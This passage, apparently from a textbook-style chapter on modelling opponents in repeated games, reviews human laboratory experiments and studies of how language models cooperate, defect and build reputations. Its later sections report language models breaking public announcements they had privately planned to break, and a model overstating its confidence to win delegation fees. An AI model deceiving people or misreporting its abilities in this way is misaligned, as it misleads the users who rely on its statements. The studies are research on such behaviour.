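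The next step is to change the list and see whether the best plan changes. For example, a player in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used for Row and Column above might compare two plans: always defecting, or cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting for the rest of the match.

| Assumed opponents | Always defect | Cooperate until the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
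| 10% tit-for-tat, 90% always defect | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| 10% tit-for-tat, 20% always cooperate, 70% always defect | 6.15 | 5.30 |

Adding enough opponents who always cooperate reverses which plan earns more, because the player can exploit them in every round. The two plans earn the same when these opponents make up about 11 percent of the population, so their share is worth estimating carefully. A player who could tell them from tit-for-tat opponents would do better than with either plan.

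If 1 percent of opponents are of an unknown type that follows some other fixed rule, they can change the difference between the two plans by at most about 0.5 points (1 percent of 20 × 2.5). Cooperating is ahead by 0.95 points with the opponents in the top row, so it stays ahead whatever that rule is.

This limit doesn't apply to strategic opponents, who may change their own play because a rare type is possible. If they make up much of the population, a type with a 1 percent share can affect what the other 99 percent do. The player should then remove each rare type from the model in turn, or replace it with a similar one, such as a punisher that forgives after ten rounds. If the predicted outcome disappears, it depended on that type, and the player shouldn't rely heavily on it without evidence that such opponents exist.

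## How people play when opponents may be machines

A player listing opponent types for a match against people needs to know how often people act like committed types and how they respond when they think their opponent might be one. Economists study both in laboratory games by putting programs among the participants, or by paying some participants in a way that makes it worthwhile to act like a committed type.

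### Tit-for-tat programs among people

Andreoni and Miller varied the chance that a participant in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma would meet a program that played tit-for-tat. *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes four versions of the experiment, each with 200 choices per participant.

| Version | Games | Chance that the opponent is a tit-for-tat program |
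|---|---|---|
| Partners | 20 games of ten rounds | None |
| Computer50 | 20 games of ten rounds | 50 percent |
| Computer0 | 20 games of ten rounds | 0.1 percent |
| Strangers | 200 games of one round | None |

On a scale where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives 0, a lone defector got 2.67 and a lone cooperator lost 1.33. Suppose that every opponent who doesn't play tit-for-tat always defects, and that a player can either always defect or cooperate until the opponent defects or the last round arrives, then defect from then on. Against tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan earns nine points more than always defecting, because the player gets 1 in each of the first nine rounds and collects the 2.67 at the end instead of at the start. Against a defector, it earns 1.33 less. Cooperating is therefore better if the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is above 1.33 / (9 + 1.33),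 or about 13 percent.

A 50 percent chance is far above that threshold. At 0.1 percent, the programs alone give nobody a reason to cooperate, so any cooperation has to come from what people expect of each other.

Cooperation was highest in Computer50 and lowest in Strangers. Partners and Computer0 were in between and did not differ statistically significantly from each other, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a program had no measurable effect. By the end of the session, more than 60 percent of participants in each of the three repeated versions cooperated in round 1. Cooperation stayed above 50 percent for at least six rounds and fell below 10 percent in the last round. In Strangers, it was below 30 percent in the final ten games.

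Andreoni and Miller take this as strong support for the reputation model, but the comparison with Computer50 has a weakness. Participants there expected tit-for-tat and also met it in about half their games, and an opponent that returns cooperation keeps it going whatever people believe. First moves are a cleaner measure, and in round 1 people cooperated slightly more in Partners than in Computer50. The programs seem to have made cooperation last longer without making people more willing to start it.

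People also cooperated when they had no reputation to build. Andreoni and Miller found that cooperation in the Strangers condition persisted through all 200 games, and concluded that a significant number of people are altruists. They call this "homemade altruism" because participants bring it with them to the laboratory. If participants already thought that one person in five would return cooperation, another tenth of a percent would not have changed their decisions, which may explain why the announced 0.1 percent made no difference.

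### Borrowers who may be honest

Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used payoffs instead of programs to create committed types. A borrower faces eight lenders in turn, and each lender sees how the borrower treated the earlier ones. A few borrowers have "honest" payoffs, which make repaying more profitable than defaulting.

| What happens | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
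|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, then repayment | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, then default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender gains by lending if the chance of repayment is above 110/140, or about 79 percent. The solution resembles the one for the chain store, with 110/140 in place of b. The last of the eight lenders lends if the probability that the borrower is honest is above 79 percent. That threshold is (110/140)², or about 62 percent, for the lender before, and about 14.5 percent for the first.

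Suppose 10 percent of borrowers have honest payoffs and everyone knows it. The first lender then refuses to lend. Later lenders learn nothing about the borrower from that refusal and have higher thresholds for lending, so they refuse too.

Camerer and Weigelt's participants played many eight-round games, and their play came to roughly match the equilibrium, except that borrowers repaid later in the game and more often than it predicts. This makes sense if lenders added a "homemade" prior of 17 percent to the announced probability of an honest borrower. In the example, if lenders think 17 percent of ordinary borrowers will also prefer to repay, the total share they expect to prefer repaying rises from 10 percent to about 25 percent, and the equilibrium changes completely.

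| Round | Probability that the borrower is honest | Lender lends | Ordinary borrower repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 25% | Always | Always |
| 3 | 25% | Always | 79% |
| 4 | 30% | 64% | 69% |
| 5 | 38% | 64% | 65% |
| 6 | 49% | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 62% | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 79% | 64% | Never |

The rows from round 4 on apply only if the borrower has received and repaid every earlier loan, because a single default or refusal ends lending permanently. About 7 percent of borrowers would still get a loan in round 7.

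In the experiments, too, lenders learned to lend almost always in early rounds and seldom in rounds 7 and 8. Ordinary borrowers rarely defaulted early and usually defaulted in the last two rounds if they got a loan. The players probably hadn't worked out a table like this one, and Camerer, Ho and Chong propose a simpler explanation in which nobody thinks about types. Lenders learn from earlier rounds of the current game and from the same round of earlier games. Most borrowers understand this, so they repay early loans to teach lenders that lending is safe, and default when they have too little left to gain from teaching.

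This model correctly predicted 76 percent of choices in games that the researchers had set aside for testing. A quantal response equilibrium, in which players do update beliefs about types but make mistakes, correctly predicted 72 percent. But its fit depended on the implausible assumption that 91 percent of ordinary borrowers were expected to act as if they were honest, so it missed the jump in defaults at the end.

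The equilibrium also makes counterintuitive predictions about changes in payoffs. If an ordinary borrower got 200 for defaulting instead of 150, the repayment rates in the table would stay the same, but lenders would lend 74 percent of the time from round 4 on, up from 64 percent. Lenders would have to lend more often because otherwise the borrower would have no reason to keep repaying. Camerer, Ho and Chong report that later experiments, including one by Neral and Ochs (1992), did not confirm such predictions.

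Results from the chain-store game are similar. Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one store face a series of different entrants over eight rounds. Weak stores often fought every entrant in the early rounds, even when the experimenters had created no strong stores. In Kreps and Wilson's model, no price wars occur if everyone is sure that the store is weak, so participants must have had doubts of their own or been teaching entrants to stay away. Jung and colleagues also rejected several of the model's more detailed predictions.

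The main difficulty in predicting how people play is the homemade part of their beliefs, which is the share of committed opponents they assume on top of the announced share. Estimates of this added share are mostly between 10 and 20 percent, which in short games is often enough to determine whether cooperation is worthwhile.

### Few individuals follow the predicted path

Average cooperation can fall as the theory predicts even when some players don't behave as it says. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues therefore looked at individual pairs in *Cooperation without Reputation* (1996). In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 800 points if both cooperated and 350 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 1,000 and the cooperator got nothing. More points gave a player a better chance of winning one dollar in a lottery.

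Forty students played 20 one-round games, matched so that no choice could affect how a later opponent played. They cooperated 38 percent of the time in the first ten games and 22 percent in the last ten. Another thirty students played two ten-round games after practicing with single rounds, and cooperated 52 percent in the first and 57 percent in the second.

From the later one-round games, Cooper and colleagues estimate that 12.5 percent of players were altruists. Hardly any of these players cooperated every time, so the researchers describe them as preferring to cooperate if they expect the other player to do so. Such players make a reputation for cooperating valuable. By the same calculation as for Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, a selfish player in the ten-round game should cooperate if at least 8 percent of opponents return cooperation and the rest always defect. The estimated share is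 higher than that, so one would expect some cooperation from selfish players.

However, the students kept cooperating for longer than the theory predicts. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues compare with their data, selfish players randomize, and cooperation starts at almost 70 percent and falls below 10 percent by round 5. A selfish player will cooperate in round 9 only if they think the opponent is at least 31 percent likely to be an altruist. Cooperation has to fall quickly to make that belief reasonable, because cooperating is good evidence of altruism only if most selfish players would have defected. The students instead cooperated more than half the time through round 9. In round 10, when no selfish player should cooperate, 14 of the 60 choices were still cooperative.

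Cooper and colleagues counted it as a contradiction of the theory if a player cooperated after either player had defected, or cooperated in the last round. By this measure, only 3 of the 30 pairs were fully consistent with the theory. Of the 60 individual players, 15 were fully consistent with it.

The test of pairs is strict. If the first defection comes in round 5, the two players still have ten moves to make, and a single error rules the pair out. Cooper and colleagues put the error rate of selfish players in one-round games at 14 percent. At that rate, a pair trying to follow the theory would make all ten moves without an error only 22 percent of the time. But errors can't explain five rounds of cooperation at more than five times the predicted rate, so the time path is the better evidence against this equilibrium.

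A model that combines altruists with selfish imitators does somewhat better and fits 30 percent of pairs perfectly, but it still incorrectly predicts how play changes over time.

### What people learn from experience

In 1986 Reinhard Selten, who devised the chain-store paradox, and Rolf Stoecker studied how people's play changes with experience. Participants played 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemma games, each against a new opponent. According to Embrey and colleagues, both players cooperated until someone defected, and both defected from then on, in 18 percent of the first five games and 96 percent of the last five. Between games 13 and 25, the average round in which people intended to start defecting fell from 9.2 to 7.4. They seem to have learned backward induction slowly, one round at a time.

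Andreoni and Miller's data seem to show players defecting later as they gained experience. In the Partners and Computer50 conditions, the first defection came, on average, before round 2 in the first game and after round 5 in the last.

The two results may well be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Selten and Stoecker inferred intentions partly from written comments and left out many participants in earlier games. Andreoni and Miller counted every pair, including the many early pairs in which someone defected immediately. If people learn both to cooperate at the start and to defect sooner near the end, the average first defection can come later even as intended defection comes earlier. In one experiment, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) found that, with practice, people cooperated more in the early rounds and less in the late ones. Participants learned more slowly when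 chance partly determined the payoffs.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed data from five earlier experiments and found that the results conflict on whether play moves towards backward induction. The experiments used different payoffs and numbers of rounds, which could matter because the threshold calculated above depends on both. In a game of n rounds, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and a lone cooperator loses L, cooperating is the better choice if the share of opponents who return cooperation is above L / (n − 1 + L).

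| Experiment | Rounds | L | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 0.78 | 8% |
| Friedman and Oprea (2012), lower-loss games | 8 | 0.67 | 9% |
| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 2.33 | 21% |
| Dal Bó (2005), longer games | 4 | 0.83 or 1.17 | 22% or 28% |
| Friedman and Oprea, higher-loss games | 8 | 4 | 36% |
| Dal Bó, shorter games | 2 | 0.83 or 1.17 | 45% or 54% |

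The results fit these numbers fairly well. Friedman and Oprea found that cooperation grew with experience when the payoffs favored it and shrank when they didn't. In Dal Bó's games, cooperation fell with experience but was still 20 percent in the four-round version after ten games. The formula leaves out the temptation to defect, which affects when cooperation ends but not whether it is worth starting.

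The longest experiment suggests that the unravelling stops. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection moved earlier for about a week and then mostly stopped moving. Around 40 percent of the players never defected first, even though this cost them a good deal of money. In practice these players were commitment types, even though the experimenters had not planted any.

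Whether a selfish player should defect before the others do depends on the payoffs and on how many people never defect first. Suppose 40 percent of opponents never do, and the other 60 percent start defecting in round 8. Once either player defects, both defect until the end.

| Plan | Total with Andreoni and Miller's payoffs | Total with Cooper and colleagues' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Start defecting in round 7 | 8.67 | 7.44 |
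| Start defecting in round 8 | 8.07 | 7.58 |
| Cooperate until the opponent defects, then defect in round 10 in any case | 8.07 | 7.91 |

With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, a player does best by defecting one round before the 60 percent do. If all of them saw this, they would move to round 7, and then to round 6. With Cooper and colleagues' payoffs, a lone defector gains little, and the 40 percent make it worthwhile to wait until the end, so cooperation doesn't start to unravel. Knowing how experienced players are is therefore not enough to predict when they will defect. An estimate based on one set of payoffs can be off by several rounds for another.

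People also seem to reason only one step ahead about when an opponent will defect. Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of participants choose moves together as teams and recorded their discussions. The teams tried to guess when the other side would defect and defect one round sooner, without considering that the other side might be thinking the same. They defected earlier than individuals did, but cooperation never disappeared.

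Friedman and Oprea also ran a version in continuous time, in which players could switch at any moment and earned money continuously. Cooperation rose sharply, because a player gains almost nothing by defecting first if the opponent reacts at once. In any game that allows such fast moves, a program that can respond within a fraction of a second leaves its opponent less to gain from defecting first than a person would.

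### Information about the opponent

Cox and colleagues (2015) ran a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first in every round. Cooperation rose when they showed first movers how their opponent had played in an earlier experiment. If cooperation came only from uncertainty about types, this information should have weakened it. They propose instead a model in which people play tit-for-tat until a round they have chosen in advance and defect from then on. People choose that round from simple guesses about what the opponent will do, without considering how the opponent is reasoning.

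An honest record may therefore help a cooperative agent more than leaving opponents uncertain about it. This result comes from one setting, and a record full of late defections could have the opposite effect.

People also draw conclusions from an opponent's decision to play at all. Hauk and Nagel (2001) let participants take a sure payment, worth more than mutual defection, instead of playing a ten-round game. Those who chose to play cooperated much more than participants who had no choice. But many stayed out. When they were counted, overall cooperation was no higher if a refusal affected only the refuser's own choice, and significantly lower if both sides had to agree. Schneider and Weber (2013) let people choose how many rounds to play together. Conditional cooperators were more likely to pick long matches, and those matches had more cooperation than equally long ones that the experimenters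 imposed.

### Playing against a known program

A participant who knows an opponent's rule has no type to infer and no reputation to build, and only has to calculate how to respond. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) tested how well people do this. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end against robots they knew to be using grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

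Let T be the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Against a grim trigger program, cooperating in every round is best if the chance of another round is above (T − R)/(T − P), and defecting from the start is best if it is below. With Row and Column's earlier payoffs (T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0), the threshold is one third. In the experiment it was one half, and Duffy and colleagues varied the chance of another round so that cooperation was only sometimes the best choice.

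This design makes strategic mistakes easy to recognize, because the program's next move is always predictable. For example, cooperating after a defection only loses points, since the program will never cooperate again.

The same move could be a reasonable attempt to make peace with a human opponent. Someone used to dealing with people might try it against a program out of habit, or to test whether the program behaves as described in the instructions.

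When a bot plays people, the threat of permanent punishment deters only those who think it through before they defect. If some opponents defect and then try to return to cooperation, a bot that never resumes cooperation will lose many rounds of mutual gain. With Row and Column's payoffs and ten rounds left, accepting the offer is worth up to 10 points, while exploiting it once and defecting to the end is worth 1.5. But forgiving too easily encourages opponents to defect in the first place.

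In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents each play three 100-round games against a computer that copied the player's last move only some of the time. They used two rates of copying to see whether players would respond to a small difference, as a payoff-maximizing player would.

Suppose that in a long match with Row and Column's payoffs, the program copies the player's last move with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. A player who always cooperates averages 2q − 1 a round, and one who always defects averages 1.5 × (1 − q). These averages are equal when q = 5/7, or about 71 percent.

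| Chance that the program copies | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 75 percent | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A difference of ten percentage points in how reliably the program copies therefore reverses the best plan, and a casual observer could easily overlook it. In ten rounds, these two programs would copy 6.5 and 7.5 moves on average, so a player in a short game has to rely mostly on prior beliefs. In 100 rounds, the length of Pool and Grofman's games, the averages would be 65 and 75, and a player who kept count could usually tell which program it faced.

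All the programs in these experiments followed a rule that can be stated in one or two sentences, and participants either knew the rule or could discover it by playing. A person who sees a label such as "language model" learns that the opponent is a machine but not how it will respond to a defection, so these experiments can't show how people would react to that label. They suggest that a bot designer who wants people to cooperate should make the bot return cooperation reliably and quickly rather than rely on an announcement.

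## What kinds of opponent language models make

Knowing that an account runs a language model is little help in predicting how it will play. In the cooperation games that Affonso ran with 25 models, average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A useful prior therefore requires estimates of how likely the opponent is to run each model and how each model plays this game with this prompt.

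### Turning records of play into a prior

The estimate starts from a list of candidate rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) gives a short list that covers more than 75 percent of the human play in several earlier experiments. It includes always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, tit-for-tat, a "suspicious" tit-for-tat that starts by defecting, and grim trigger. Language models may not follow any of these rules exactly.

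Economists often use the strategy frequency estimation method to estimate, from records of play, what share of players uses each strategy on a fixed list. The method assumes that each player follows one of these strategies with occasional errors, and it finds the shares that make the observed moves most likely. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) applied it with six strategies to people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an AI. About 56 percent of people played grim trigger when they could exchange messages only before the game. When they could exchange messages repeatedly, the share playing grim trigger was 43 points lower, and 40 percent always cooperated. The researchers kept their list short because short games provide little evidence for distinguishing strategies. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always cooperating, for example, produce the same moves until someone defects.

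If the player can run the opponent's model, counts from test games are enough to set a prior, provided the player adds one imaginary game with each result. If a model cooperates in the last round of 12 out of 20 test games, the estimate is 13/22, or 59 percent. If it never cooperates in the last round of 61 games, the estimate is 1/63, or 1.6 percent. This is better than zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a prior of zero, whatever the opponent does later.

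### Three ways to play the last round

Affonso's models played 38 games, including ten classed as cooperation games. Four of those ten were prisoner's dilemmas, and the others included public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pool. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and a set of scripts. Nine frontier models played only against scripts, facing each script once in each game. The prompt always included the payoffs, the earlier moves and the total number of rounds.

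The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% | 72% | 1.5% |
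| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |

Affonso distinguishes three patterns. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperates in the last round of most games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperates until round 9 and then always defects, and GPT-5 Nano defects throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls between the first two.

These rates average over all opponents, including scripts that always defect. Claude Opus 4.6 defected in 43 percent of last rounds, but it rarely cooperated after a defection, so many of these defections probably came in games where the opponent had already defected rather than against cooperative partners. It cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, so the end of the game made no visible difference.

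The samples are small. A note in the paper gives 7 to 20 games per model, but the percentages for Claude Opus 4.6 match the 72 games listed elsewhere (41 out of 72 is 56.9 percent). If those games were independent, Claude's true last-round rate could plausibly be from 45 to 68 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's zero out of 61 fits a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

A selfish opponent needs to know these last-round rates to decide when to defect. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose an opponent has cooperated for eight rounds and will retaliate against any defection.

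| Plan for the last two rounds | Opponent would still cooperate in round 10 | Opponent defects in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in both | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Waiting until round 10 is better if more than half of such opponents would still cooperate in that round. It would be the right plan against a model that cooperates with a loyal partner to the end, but not against Gemini 3 Pro.

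Affonso also describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as close to grim trigger, because the Gemini models cooperate even less often than the Claude models after a defection. This is weak evidence for the distinction, since the two rules differ only once the opponent has gone back to cooperating. A player who might defect by mistake needs a separate count of what the model does after the player returns to cooperation.

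### Reputation building or a rule about last rounds

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's play as the reputation building that Kreps and colleagues described. The model's written reasoning fits this account. Trust and reputation come up often in the Gemini 3 models' reasoning through round 9, and the focus shifts to strategy and defection in round 10.

The moves also partly fit. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best response to tit-for-tat with the standard payoffs. In the reputation equilibria described earlier, at least one strategic player also starts to defect before the last round, and Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation fell from 66 percent in round 5 to 54 percent in round 9. But Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation fell further over the same rounds, from 79 to 56 percent, even though it showed no reaction to the end of the game. Both declines may just be retaliation against scripts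 that defected.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned a rule during training, such as "return cooperation, but defect in the last round". Discussions of the prisoner's dilemma often give this advice. The change in vocabulary doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model following the rule would also tend to write about trust when it cooperates and about strategy when it defects.

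Changing the value of a reputation while keeping the last round fixed would be a better test than hiding or moving the last round. Both explanations predict the same result when the last round is hidden or moved, so that test would only show whether the model reacts to the stated end or to the number ten.

| Change to the game | Prediction if the model builds a reputation | Prediction if it follows a last-round rule |
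|---|---|---|
| The prompt doesn't say when the game ends | No sudden drop in round 10 | No sudden drop in round 10 |
| The prompt says that round 6 is the last | Defects in round 6 | Defects in round 6 |
| The next opponent will see what the model did in round 10 | Has a reason to cooperate in round 10 | Defects in round 10 |
| The model knows that its opponent will cooperate in 90 percent of rounds whatever happens | Defects from round 1 | Cooperates until round 9 |

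Some experiments have already varied what models know about when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran a 15-round prisoner's dilemma without telling the models how long it would last. The seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, cooperated 94 percent of the time in the first two rounds and 89 percent in the last five. Either explanation would predict this, as the table shows.

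Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that the largest model tested responded to whether a game had a fixed end, but usually not to being told it was the last round. The study used older Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, in a ten-round public goods game where players could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. When the prompt identified the last round, the model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. People in a comparable experiment contributed about 0.9 tokens less with each round.

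Teo concludes that the model retrieves a response to the category of game and doesn't reason backwards from the end. That seems a fair description of this model, but it can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro reacts to the last round. Teo suggests that larger models may be able to do backward induction, though a learned rule for the last round would produce the same drop.

A more gradual decline would be better evidence that a model weighs what remains of the game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent in a quantity-choosing game raised its quantity slightly above the cooperative level in round 9 and played its exact best response in the last round. *SODE* (2026) instead tests whether the first defection moves to earlier rounds as agents play more games. People in Selten and Stoecker's experiment showed this shift, but a fixed rule would not produce it.

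A model's written reasoning about when a game will end is a poor guide to how it plays. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), an OpenAI model wrote that the game had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, but still cooperated to build trust for any later rounds.

### Changes between versions

A prior for one version of a model can be badly wrong for the next version. The table shows average cooperation in Affonso's cooperation games for models of roughly the same class, from oldest to newest.

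| Model line | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50%, GPT-4.1 Mini 39%, GPT-5 Mini 6% |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 54%, GPT-5.3 23%, GPT-5.4 48% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8%, Gemini 2.5 29%, Gemini 3 57% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56%, Gemini 3.1 36% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude Opus 4.5 70%, Claude Opus 4.6 72% |

Cooperation fell across OpenAI's mini models and rose across Google's Flash models. It also more than doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, two of OpenAI's larger models. Affonso's headline figure of a 33-fold fall at OpenAI compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller class of model. The fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is eightfold, which is still large enough to make a forecast badly wrong.

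A model's average cooperation rate can also stay nearly the same from one version to the next while its last-round rate changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated 69 and 71 percent of the time overall, but 32 and 59 percent of the time in the last round. By the calculation above, that difference could change whether an opponent should defect in round 9 or wait.

Comparisons between cheap and expensive models need more care, because the models faced different opponents. From round 2 on, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 31 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. But Opus's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Haiku's. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had kept its own response rates, the gap would have been about 17 points. The models' own choices caused some of the difference in their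 opponents' behavior, since cooperating with tit-for-tat brings more cooperation in return.

The newest models in this experiment were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Earlier versions differed so much that these results are more useful for deciding what to measure in a new model than for predicting how it will play.

### Announcements and broken promises

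Many agents can talk before they move, so a player also needs to know how reliable a model's promises are. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five over ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, took turns announcing a move to the group, and then chose their actual move, which could differ from the one they had announced. After each round, they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others. All three models now have successors or newer rivals.

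The table gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the first and last rounds, in groups where all five ran the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 90, then 92 | 100, then 21 | 96, then 98 |
| Public goods | 97, then 5 | 100, then 8 | 89, then 90 |
| Volunteer's dilemma (one player must give something up or all lose) | 10, then 33 | 60, then 58 | 98, then 70 |
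| Weakest link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 57, then 11 | 0, then 0 | 72, then 10 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the weakest-link game, where players gain by matching each other, but always broke its announcement in the first round of the restaurant game.

Claude's groups became more honest in the restaurant game without becoming more cooperative. In this game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Everyone gets 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. Claude's groups earned almost exactly 2 in every round, which means they kept ordering expensive dishes. They were more honest only because they stopped announcing cheap ones. The Llama groups announced expensive dishes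 but ordered cheap ones, and earned close to 3.

In the public goods game, GPT-5.2's announcements became honest as its contributions fell almost to zero. Claude's contributions rose to about two of the five available tokens. A player who tracked only broken promises would have given the two models nearly the same reputation by the last round.

In the restaurant game, agents had privately planned to break most of the announcements they broke, but the prompts may have encouraged this. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would tell the others, which suggests that the two could differ. The final prompt then included a reminder of the agent's plan.

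A player who relies on such announcements can do badly in a mixed group. In the restaurant game, a single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT agents earned 0.82 a round, while they averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. It did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding.

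Llama lost money because it believed the others' promises and also tended to return the cooperation they had announced. Belief alone wouldn't have caused the loss, since a selfish diner who believed every promise would still order the expensive dish. Switching to that dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.20 to their share of the bill, which leaves them 3.80 better off whatever the others order.

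Whether the Llama agents were exploited also depended on the mix of models. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 on average and the GPT agents 1.53. When two Llama agents played with three Claude agents, they again did much worse than the Claude agents.

A player should treat an announcement as evidence whose strength depends on the model, the game and the round. GPT-5.2's promise to contribute was almost worthless in the first round of the public goods game, but by the last round its announcements were accurate 95 percent of the time. In games like the restaurant bill, a simple precaution is to choose a move that would be acceptable even if every announcement were false.

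### A model that underrates its own reputation

Models may also misjudge how much their reputation is worth. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. Before each task, the agent learns how likely it is to succeed and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is, and sees the outcome only if they delegate the task.

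In the two-round version, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If users expected every agent to be honest, they would blame bad luck when a confident report was followed by a failure. A strategic agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation. How much it exaggerates in equilibrium depends on whether its reputation would survive a failure and on how much it values the next fee.

The researchers then had one language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 percent of those it would probably complete. Where a strategic agent should always exaggerate, the model did so only 72 percent of the time.

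The model's own forecasts help explain this restraint. On average, it forecast a 68 percent chance that the user would delegate after a confident report, when delegation was certain. When no outcome could damage its reputation, it forecast earning less than half of the next round's fee. Its reports were nearly always the best choice given these forecasts. It held back because its forecasts overstated how suspicious users were and how fragile its reputation was.

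This model fits neither the honest type nor the fully strategic type in the theory. Like the strategic type, it exaggerates more when the current fee matters more. But someone whose prior included only those two types would overestimate how much a dishonest agent exaggerates when its reputation is secure.

The model also exaggerated when it answered real mathematics questions and had to judge its own chances of being correct. When it reported confidence of at least 90 percent, 87 percent of its answers were correct outside the game, compared with 74 percent inside it. The user in the two-round game was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to such reports.

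### How far an estimate carries over

Rewording the instructions can change a model's apparent type. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also ran a bluffing game in which players receive a private number, may claim a higher one, and can challenge each other's claims. When its number was low, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 percent of the time with the original instructions and 65 to 67 percent with two shorter descriptions of the same payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 to 59 percent of the time with all three versions. The original instructions used the word "bluff", and the others displayed the allowed range of claims in each round, so it isn't clear which change mattered.

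An owner's instructions can affect how a model plays more than the choice of model does. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) asked early versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard to play trust games as a selfish or an unselfish person. The assigned role changed their play more than switching to another model or another version of the game did. These were the public chatbots of late 2023 and early 2024, so the exact figures are out of date. But owners can still give newer models such roles, and opponents usually can't see the instructions.

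Adding a chat channel has less predictable effects. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of agents exchange words or strings of numbers before moving. Each agent ran on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral Large or DeepSeek-V3 and was given a cooperative or selfish personality. Messages tended to reduce cooperation in pairs that included a selfish agent, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

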